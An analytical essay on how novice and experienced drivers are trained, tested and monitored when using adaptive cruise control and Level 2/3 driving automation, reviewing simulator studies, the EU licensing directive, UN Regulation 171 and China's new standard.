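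Part of the gap between what drivers know and what they do may therefore be statistical. But the example also suggests that improving knowledge further is often the wrong aim. Raising the chance of recognition from 50% to 75% would help as much as raising knowledge from 60% to 90%, and once nearly everyone knows the limit, explaining it further can add very little.

Memory is another part of the problem. In *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles*, Shaw, Large and Burnett (2020) argue that drivers need an accurate mental model to understand what to do, but that retrieving an explanation from long-term memory takes effort, which poorly suits a task that requires quick, smooth action. The Australian driver who knew that ACC would not stop for a red light, but forgot this while approaching one, had this difficulty.

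Airline pilots learn emergency procedures by heart. A memorised list is quick to recall, but people find it hard to learn and adapt if they do not know the reasons for its steps. Shaw and colleagues therefore tried to teach drivers both an explanation and a routine.

### The CHAT routine for experienced drivers

The routine is called CHAT, for "check, assess, take over", and is meant for takeover requests in a Level 3 car:

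- Check: your own readiness, any hazards, all the mirrors and the blind spot.
- Assess: your position, the road, the situation and what you will have to do next.
- Take over: only then turn to the steering wheel and pedals.

Trainees spent 15 minutes on a slide presentation with recorded narration, which explained the levels of automation, the limits of a Level 3 system and the driver's responsibilities, and then introduced CHAT. Trainees viewed a traffic scene from above, imagined that their car had just issued a takeover request, and worked out what they would need to check. The narrator then pointed out the vehicles ahead, behind and in the blind spot, and explained how each might affect the driver's next move.

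A comparison group spent the same 15 minutes reading a manual modelled on one for a car already on sale. The researchers analysed data from 24 drivers, who had all been driving for more than three years and for 14 years on average. The drivers used a simulator at the University of Nottingham, in which the car took over on a dual carriageway for about ten minutes. While it drove, they could do whatever they liked with things they had brought from home. The car then gave them 60 seconds to prepare, followed by a ten-second countdown, after which they had to change lanes and leave at the next exit. During the 60 seconds, another car drove up close behind them and stayed there.

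| Measure | CHAT training (11 drivers) | Manual (13 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror checks during automated driving | 37.8 | 15.8 |
| Mirror checks from the request until manual driving | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| Noticed the car close behind | 10 of 11 | 3 of 13 |
| First look at the road after the request | 7.3 s | 21.3 s |
| Finished with their other activity | 9.1 s | 32.5 s |
| Time spent preparing to change lanes | 4.3 s | 2.3 s |

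These differences are large for such a short lesson, but the University of Nottingham (2020) exaggerated one of them when it announced the results. It said that drivers who had read the manual took almost ten times longer to pay full attention to driving. They took about 3.6 times as long, measured from the takeover request.

The two groups did not differ in how well they controlled the car afterwards, which is unsurprising because the training did not teach car control and the drivers had plenty of time. Drivers who had read the manual trusted the automation more after their one uneventful drive, while the CHAT group's trust did not change.

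The result for mirror checks is not strong evidence, because the researchers told drivers to check their mirrors and then, within the hour, counted how often they did so. The researchers acknowledge that the training probably motivated drivers to behave in a particular way. The car close behind is a better test because nobody had told the drivers to expect it.

The trial also does not show that the CHAT acronym helped. No group received the explanation of the driver's responsibilities without the acronym, so the explanation alone might have produced the same results. The researchers say that a checklist cannot replace knowledge, training and practice.

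CHAT also suits planned handovers better than emergencies. Drivers in many takeover experiments had five to eight seconds, which is too short to work through the whole list. A driver in an emergency might do better with a shorter rule, such as braking first and checking the mirror before steering.

Shaw and colleagues describe an earlier Nottingham experiment that suggests why drivers need more than repetition. Participants commuted in a simulated Level 3 car every day for a week. Over the week they became better at controlling the car after a handover, but they continued their other activities for longer and put less effort into working out what was happening around them.

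### Adding practice for novices

In *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, Wang, Wang and colleagues tested training that included takeover practice. Their 48 participants were novice drivers aged 18 to 30 who had held a Chinese licence for no more than a year and had driven less than 5,000 km in the past year. None had used ACC or lane centering.

The researchers assigned 16 people to each of three programmes. The basic programme taught participants only how to use the system. The knowledge-and-attitude programme began with a discussion of recent crashes that involved automation. An instructor then explained the limits of Level 3 systems and how a demanding task slows a person's return to driving. Participants also watched videos of accidents and learned about liability under Chinese law.

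The full programme added practice in a simulator. Trainees learned to stop the other task and scan the key areas around the car, then switch off the automation by braking, steering or pressing a button, and then watch the traffic and choose a manoeuvre. They practised this sequence four times and received feedback on their speed and accuracy after each attempt.

In the test, each driver took over control four times, with 6 or 10 seconds' warning of roadworks or dense fog. Before each takeover, they did either sums at their own pace or a memory task that presented numbers at a fixed pace. The table shows what each part of the training added.

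| Outcome | Knowledge and attitude, compared with basic training | Full programme, compared with knowledge and attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Time to take over | 0.85 s shorter | No significant difference |
| Share of time looking at the task | 14.6 points lower | 8.2 points lower, but not significant (p = 0.06) |
| Share of time looking at the road ahead | 10.7 points higher | No significant difference |
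| Share of time looking at the roadside and sky | No significant difference | 5.5 points higher |
| Share of time looking at the mirrors | No significant difference | 0.3 points higher |
| Average distance from the middle of the lane | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Self-rated workload, out of 20 | No significant difference | 1.6 points lower |

Knowledge and attitude training made these novices take over sooner, by enough to save about 28 metres of travel at 120 km/h, but practice did not. Wang and colleagues think the training worked because it emphasised responsibility. They cite a 2024 experiment by DeGuzman and Donmez in which drivers trained on their responsibilities took over sooner than drivers trained on the system's limits.

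The effect of practice on steering is doubtful. Drivers who completed the full programme stayed 11 cm closer to the middle of the lane than those with basic training, but not significantly closer than the knowledge-and-attitude group. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the full programme was better than both other types of training.

Wider scanning was expected to be the clearest gain from practice. The researchers measured scanning as the area of the smallest outline containing all the points a driver looked at. The full programme produced the largest area when drivers worked at their own pace, but the programmes did not differ when the task set the pace. Drivers who cannot pause a task apparently find it hard to use what they have learned about scanning.

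The size of this gain is uncertain because the figures are inconsistent. The researchers report that the full programme exceeded knowledge and attitude training by 0.21, and that knowledge and attitude training exceeded basic training by 0.19. The full programme should then exceed basic training by 0.40, but they report 0.10. Also, most of the extra looking went to the roadside and sky, not to the mirrors, where a driver would see a faster car coming. The drivers scanned before the takeover request, while the car was still driving itself.

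Another possible explanation for the faster takeovers, less favourable to the training, is that drivers were more likely to be looking at the road already when the request came, since both groups that received attitude training spent less time on the other task. That is good for safety, but drivers lose some of what a Level 3 car offers. Part of the attitude training warned about neglecting "supervisory duties", which belong to Level 2, so that lesson might be more useful there.

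*A behavioral inoculation method to improve critical takeover performance of novice drivers*, by Chai, Weng and colleagues, describes a method that is also meant for new drivers of Level 3 cars. Psychologists use "inoculation" to mean exposing people to a mild challenge so that they cope better with a severe one. For takeovers, this would mean letting novices face manageable difficulties in safety before they face a dangerous one on the road.

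### Training where novices look

Novices could also learn to look in the right places before they use any automation. In *Effects of Cognitive, Simulator, and Real-World Training on Novice Driver Gaze Behaviour*, Lawrence and Radhakrishnan (2026) randomly assigned 30 people in and around Chennai, India, aged 18 to 27 and with a year or less of driving experience, to three kinds of training. The study did not involve driver-assistance systems.

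Each group of ten trained once a day for ten days. The cognitive group did computer exercises in which they responded to a target that appeared either where a cue had led them to expect it or somewhere unexpected, and tapped targets on a screen as quickly as they could. The simulator group drove a fixed route in a commercial taxi-driving game, with a steering wheel and pedals. The road group drove about six kilometres through the city with an instructor. Everyone received feedback after each session.

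Before and after the ten days, all participants did the computer exercises, drove in the game, and watched a driving video while a webcam tracked their eyes. The cognitive group improved most on the computer exercises, and the simulator group improved most in the game, with fewer wrong turns and lane deviations. During the video, attention to the rear-view mirror and traffic signs increased more in the road group than in the cognitive group, while attention to the road ahead increased more in the cognitive group.

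Two of these results mostly show that people get better at what they practise. The simulator group had driven the test route every day, so its members had ten chances to learn where to turn. The eye-tracking results are more interesting because none of the groups had trained by watching videos. They suggest that driving with an instructor teaches new drivers something about using their mirrors that computer exercises do not.

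On average, the participants also looked less at the dashboard and more at mirrors, signs and pedestrians after training. But the study had no untrained group, and people may look around more when they watch a video a second time. The researchers' conclusion that road training strengthened "early peripheral scanning" fits poorly with their data, because the road group looked at the mirrors later in the sequence after training than before.

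Gaze training for novices has had a better result. Wang and colleagues cite a field study by Pradhan and others of FOCAL, a programme that teaches drivers to look away from the road only briefly. Trained novices took a glance of 2.5 seconds or more inside the car in 41.9% of the scenarios, compared with 60.2% among novices given placebo training. Keeping glances short would be just as useful with ACC on.

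### Matching the training to the driver

Experienced drivers who are new to a system probably need a short explanation of its limits, a clear reminder of their continuing responsibility and, for Level 3, a routine for handovers. They do not need lessons in judging a gap in traffic. Their experience does not replace the explanation of the limits, though, as the new owners' six months with ACC showed. AAA's *When It Comes to New Vehicle Technology, Practice Doesn’t Make Perfect* (2022) attributes the knowledge of the better-informed group in that comparison partly to a brief, intensive hands-on session.

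Novices need all of this too, but they also need practice in foreseeing hazards and controlling the car. A novice who follows CHAT perfectly will look in the mirror but may still misjudge how fast the car behind is approaching. It would make sense to teach ordinary driving skills first and the systems afterwards.

This division is a reasonable inference from what each group lacks, but no trial has demonstrated it. Wang and colleagues trained only novices, and Shaw and colleagues trained only experienced drivers, using different lessons and tests. Wang and colleagues suspect that experienced drivers would gain less from the novice programme because they already make sense of the traffic around them faster, but the study did not test this.

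A direct test would randomly assign both novices and experienced drivers to receive the training or not, and then calculate

difference in benefit = (trained novices − untrained novices) − (trained experienced drivers − untrained experienced drivers)

where each term is a group's average score. This requires many more people. With four equal groups, measuring the difference in benefit as precisely as the average benefit takes about four times as many participants. An experiment with 48 drivers would have to grow to almost 200, which may be why researchers so rarely attempt it.

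Even less is known about how long the benefits of training last. Shaw and colleagues tested drivers on the day of their training, Wang and colleagues tested them immediately afterwards, and Lawrence and Radhakrishnan did not follow up their participants. The studies of owners and borrowed cars suggest that distraction can grow with use, so a driver who checks the mirrors 38 times in ten minutes on the day of training may check them far less often after three months without a problem.

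Repeating the training inside the car might help with this. Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting Drivers of Partially Automated Cars Through an Adaptive Digital In-Car Tutor*, propose a digital tutor because ordinary training takes a lot of time and money. Steve Gooding, director of the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research body that funded the CHAT trial, makes a similar suggestion in the foundation's *Introducing CHAT (CHeck, Assess and Takeover)*. About 40 million people in Britain already hold a licence and do not expect to take another test, so Gooding thinks cars may have to coach them.

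Drivers would also have to accept the coaching, since even good training will not make them safer if they skip it. Greatbatch, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems*, studied whether drivers engage with training on Level 2 systems, but not whether the training works.

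## Licence tests and vehicle rules

Drivers can skip training on assistance systems unless a rule requires it. A government can include these systems in the licence test or require cars to check that the driver is watching the road. European rules do both. Drivers take the test once, usually before they have much experience of driving or of assistance systems, while a rule about cars affects everyone who drives a car it covers.

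### What the EU requires of new drivers

*Directive (EU) 2025/2205 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) sets minimum standards for licence tests. Member states have until 26 November 2028 to write it into national law and must apply most of it from 26 November 2029. A 2006 directive remains in force until then.

The new theory test must include questions on the advantages, limitations and risks of assistance systems and automated driving. Candidates will need to know how the systems differ, where drivers can use them, what a takeover request is, and what drivers still have to do while a system is on. They must also know how a system can affect their awareness and behaviour, so the test should cover over-reliance as well as the controls. Each country chooses the content and form of its questions, and could probably comply with a few multiple-choice questions.

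In the practical test, the examiner must assess "proper use" of assistance systems, along with seat belts, mirrors and lights. But the test car need only have four wheels and be able to reach 100 km/h. Unless a country adds requirements, candidates can pass in a car that has neither adaptive cruise control nor lane-keeping assist.

Before 2015, driving test candidates in the Netherlands had to switch off assistance systems, according to DutchNews' *Dutch driving tests to include advanced car technology* (2015). The Dutch testing organisation, CBR, then decided to allow all systems except those that take over completely, such as automatic parking. Using them was still voluntary when *Assessment of Driving Proficiency When Drivers Utilize Assistance Systems* (van den Beukel, van Driel and colleagues, 2021) described the rules. Examiners judged how candidates controlled any system they chose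 to use, but only as part of driving safely overall.

### Twelve young drivers with and without ACC

Van den Beukel and colleagues also tested whether an examiner could see how ACC affects a novice's driving. Their 12 participants were aged 27 or under, with an average age of 23. The researchers call them novices but do not report how long they had held a licence. One drove a taxi at weekends, and five had used ACC occasionally.

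Each participant drove on Dutch motorways for about 40 minutes without ACC and then for another 40 minutes with it. A researcher in the car rated 29 aspects of their driving from 1 (almost never) to 4 (practically always). One of the two raters had worked as a driving instructor, but neither was a licensing examiner.

The average rating fell from 3.29 without ACC to 3.17 with it, a small but statistically significant difference. Lane changes accounted for much of it. With ACC, nine of the 12 drivers got in other people's way more often when changing lanes, and none did so less often. Six decided later, and none decided sooner. But four drivers gave merging traffic more room with ACC, and only one gave it less.

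The car itself probably caused some of these changes. ACC kept a longer gap than the drivers would have chosen, which left room for merging traffic. It also sped up only once the car was completely in the next lane, so a driver pulling out from behind a lorry entered the faster lane at the lorry's speed. A driver who knows this can press the accelerator before moving over. An examiner should therefore give little credit for the gap, but can fairly mark a driver down for a slow lane change.

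Drivers also changed lanes less often with ACC, 19 times on average compared with 29. The researchers say they compared each driver's two drives, but their figures (t = 3.141 with 22 degrees of freedom) match a test that treats the drives as coming from 24 different people, and the correct test would have 11. The difference is large enough that it would probably still be significant. It is less clear whether fewer lane changes are a bad sign, since a driver whose car slows smoothly behind a lorry may feel no need to overtake.

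Drivers were poor judges of some of their own habits. With ACC on, they rated themselves 3.33 on average for checking the blind spot before moving sideways, while the researchers rated them 2.50. Drivers who believe they are making these checks are unlikely to correct the habit without an observer.

The study has weaknesses besides its size. The researchers knew when ACC was on and expected it to make lane changes worse, which may have influenced their ratings. The drive with ACC always came second, so tiredness could have lowered scores on that drive, though familiarity with the car could have raised them. The study had no experienced group, so the problems may not be specific to novices.

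### Expert examiners in a traffic jam

Level 3 driving is harder for examiners to assess because the driver is allowed to look away. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) put eight people who train Dutch examiners in the driver's position. The trainers sat in the back of a Renault Espace with a dummy steering wheel and a live view of the road on a screen. A professional driver in the front, hidden behind a partition, imitated a system that drives in traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

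The researchers told participants that they could take their eyes off the road while the system was on. They kept watching anyway, except for a few lapses such as a quick look at a phone. "Hands-off, brain-off; for me that doesn't work," one said. They checked the mirrors, looked for the reason behind each takeover request, and often took over without being asked.

Over sessions that averaged 73 minutes, the eight participants received 84 separate takeover requests and took over another 43 times by choice. They often chose to take over to keep traffic moving, for example when the car left a gap so long that it might annoy the drivers behind. Some experimenters deliberately let such situations develop, so there might be fewer voluntary takeovers in ordinary use.

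This is good evidence of what experts think a careful driver should do, but not of how most people would behave. Participants had to describe their thoughts aloud, which makes it hard to stop paying attention. They also received a takeover request about every seven minutes, too often to settle into anything else. One participant attributed the constant checking to professional habit, and another doubted that ordinary drivers would look in the mirrors so much. The study also doesn't show how well participants controlled the car, because they took over by pressing two buttons and the hidden driver did the actual driving.

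Bazilinskyy and colleagues used a language model to sort the transcripts into themes. They then proposed that examiners check whether candidates look all around the car after a takeover request, look for the cause of the request, take over unprompted when the system obstructs traffic, and confirm whether the system is on or off. They also want candidates to master ordinary driving first, as pilots master ordinary flying before they learn to manage an advanced autopilot.

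### What an examiner can observe

EU rules require at least 25 minutes of driving on the road, and a Dutch test lasts about half an hour. The two studies suggest that this is long enough to assess some skills but not others.

| Skill | Can an examiner assess it in a short test? |
|---|---|
| Checking mirrors and blind spot with ACC on | Yes, on any road with several lanes |
| Choosing the right speed for a lane change with ACC on | Yes |
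| Knowing whether the system is on | Yes, by watching or asking |
| Understanding why the car wants the driver to take over | Partly, by asking afterwards |
| Taking over before the system obstructs traffic | Only if the traffic creates an occasion |
| Responding when the system misses a hazard | Rarely |
| Staying attentive after an hour, or after months of use | No |

At the rate in van den Beukel's study, an examiner would see about 12 lane changes in 25 minutes of motorway driving with ACC. Failures are much rarer. If they occur at random, once every T minutes on average, the chance of seeing at least one in a test of t minutes is

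P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

If an assistance system fails once an hour on average, a 25-minute test has a 34% chance of including a failure, but this falls to 0.4% if the system fails once every 100 hours. As systems improve, examiners will therefore learn less from practical tests about how candidates deal with failures. The EU directive allows countries to test reactions to hazards in simulators, and a simulator could include a stationary vehicle that ACC does not detect.

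A short test cannot show whether someone will still be watching the road next year, because candidates behave more carefully than usual, such as by ignoring their phones, when an examiner is beside them. Bazilinskyy and colleagues suggest addressing prolonged attention mainly through training.

Examiners also need to know the systems. *Introducing ADAS Evaluation Into a Driving Exam*, a Delft study, develops a scoring sheet for assistance systems that fits into the existing practical test and recommends hands-on training for the examiners who use it.

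### What the car has to check

The main international rule on Level 2 cars is *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It sets approval requirements for vehicles with systems that continuously help with both steering and speed, and entered into force on 22 September 2024. Some cars that steer and control their speed at the same time are exempt, because the regulation does not apply to steering functions approved under the older Regulation No 79 unless the manufacturer declares them part of the newer kind of system.

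The original 2024 version requires the car to monitor whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and whether the driver's eyes are on the road, the mirrors or another area relevant to driving. The dashboard does not count as a relevant area. The system must be off every time the driver starts the car, and it can become active only if the driver is wearing a seat belt and the monitoring works.

The table shows the latest moment at which each step must happen when a driver on a motorway looks down at a phone, keeps both hands on the wheel and ignores every warning. A manufacturer may act sooner or skip steps.

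| Time since looking away | What the car must do by then | Distance at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Ask the driver to look at the road, with a visual signal and usually a sound or vibration | 153 m |
| 8 s | Repeat the request more strongly, always with a sound or vibration | 244 m |
| 13 s | Tell the driver to take over the steering, or both steering and speed, at once | 397 m |
| 18 s | Begin a manoeuvre that brings the car to a safe stop | 550 m |

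A driver who lets go of the wheel but keeps watching the road gets more time. The first request may come after 10 seconds, the stronger one after 20, and the stopping manoeuvre after 30.

These warnings protect against long inattention, such as when a driver falls asleep or becomes ill. They do much less about an ordinary look at a phone. If a driver looks down when the car is 100 metres from a stationary vehicle that the system has missed, the car will reach that vehicle in 3.3 seconds, before any warning is due. The European Transport Safety Council's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* cites a 2006 study in which looking away for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash.

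Drivers might also try to avoid the warnings by looking up briefly every four seconds. The regulation allows manufacturers to count a look at the road as renewed attention after as little as 0.2 seconds. It requires them to deal with repeated short looks away, for example by demanding a longer look at the road, but lets them choose the method.

Drivers who repeatedly ignore the warnings cannot use the system again until they restart the car. The regulation requires this lockout no later than the second time the car begins the stopping manoeuvre, which is a lenient limit. A driver who has twice failed to respond to every warning can still stop, restart the car and switch the system back on.

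According to the regulation's introduction, monitoring systems recognise physical signs of inattention but cannot directly assess whether the driver's mind is on the road. In Victor and colleagues' test-track experiments, some drivers crashed while looking straight at the obstacle, and a gaze camera would have classified them as attentive.

### Distraction warnings and hands-off driving

A separate EU law, the General Safety Regulation, requires safety equipment in new cars whether or not they have Level 2. Van den Beukel and colleagues list a distraction warning and automatic emergency braking among its compulsory functions. The EU has phased the law in since 2022, and the latest stage extended equipment previously limited to certain models to all new vehicles from 7 July 2026, according to Service-Public's *New cars* (2026), a French government notice. The distraction warning could therefore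 help a novice whose car has no ACC or LKA, but not one who buys an older used car, as many new drivers do.

Regulators are moving towards letting Level 2 systems do more. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed rules that would allow a car to overtake without the driver's confirmation, with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways and on it elsewhere. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) criticises the decision. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists two proposals from April 2026. One combines more freedom for the system with stronger monitoring of the driver, and the other concerns hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h on roads similar to motorways.

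If drivers no longer have to hold the wheel, the car has to monitor their attention by tracking their eyes, so the weakness of gaze monitoring matters more.

### China's rules on user training

China's mandatory standard for combined driver assistance includes minimum requirements for user instructions and user training, as well as for the systems' functions and data recording, according to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). The standard takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers both basic lane systems and those that follow a navigation route. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) gives its number as GB 47955—2026.

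Neither report mentions a requirement to complete the training before using the system. Without such a requirement, a manufacturer could offer a course that most buyers never take. Either way, the standard will affect many people, because 70% of new passenger cars in China in 2026 have combined driver assistance, according to Xinhua.

### Novices, and experienced drivers with a new car

The EU directive puts new drivers on probation for at least two years, with stricter rules or penalties for drink-driving and measures against drug-driving and failure to wear a seat belt. The probation rules do not restrict the use of ACC or Level 2 systems. Countries may add their own rules for novices, so a government could require new drivers to drive without continuous steering assistance for their first months.

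Regulation 171 requires the car to give its first warning within five seconds of the driver looking away, regardless of the driver's experience. Using the same limit for everyone is defensible, because experienced drivers also become distracted and a camera cannot measure how well someone anticipates hazards. But looking away for five seconds may be more dangerous for a novice, who will probably take longer to work out what has changed on the road.

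The EU directive requires all drivers to have "sufficient knowledge" of assistance systems at all times, but it does not require experienced drivers who buy a new car to prove that they have it. A car licence normally lasts 15 years, and the compulsory checks at renewal concern health. The directive's introduction recommends refresher courses that cover new technology, but countries do not have to provide them and drivers do not have to attend. Someone who passes the test shortly before the new rules apply could therefore drive for another fifty years without being tested on ACC.

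Under EU law, a person who takes the practical test in an automatic normally gets a licence for automatics only, and must pass another practical test or complete at least seven hours of training to drive a manual. No comparable rule applies to someone who moves from a car without assistance to one that steers itself, although that move changes the driver's job at least as much as a change of gearbox.

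The experienced buyer does get information. Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to explain the system's capabilities and limits, the driver's responsibilities and the meaning of each warning, free of charge and in language a layperson can understand. Manufacturers must not describe the system misleadingly. But the regulation sets no requirements for drivers and, according to its introduction, cannot guarantee that they read or understand the material.

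### Compulsory instruction or better monitoring

The best argument for compulsory instruction is that voluntary information misses those who need it most, such as confident owners with poor knowledge. Drivers can also learn from instruction what they can't learn from a warning five seconds after they look away, for example that ACC may not brake for a stationary vehicle. The drivers in van den Beukel's study could have learned in a minute to accelerate before pulling out.

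However, SWOV reports that compulsory tests of traffic rules appear to have no effect on crash risk, whereas hazard perception tests seem to reduce it. The evidence is limited because people who fail a test do not get a licence, so researchers cannot compare their crashes with those of people who pass. Still, it suggests that asking candidates to recognise a situation that ACC cannot handle would be more useful than asking them to define ACC. This fits the training experiments, in which better knowledge did not reliably lead to better decisions.

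Monitoring works on every trip and does not rely on the driver remembering a lesson from years ago. It also covers people who borrow or rent a car. But it responds only after attention has visibly lapsed, and drivers may stay distracted despite the warnings, as one group did in the trial by Reagan and colleagues.

A lesson and a camera deal with different failures, so there is little reason to choose between them. The biggest gap in European law concerns experienced drivers who are new to a system, and a short lesson in the car before they first switch it on would be a cheap way to start closing that gap. Drivers already have to fasten their seat belt before the system will activate, and they could also have to answer a few questions correctly about situations it cannot handle. Some people would guess or ask someone else to answer, and anyone who later bought or borrowed the car would need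 the lesson too. Before making the lesson compulsory everywhere, regulators should have manufacturers give it to a random half of new buyers and compare how the two groups drive several months later.
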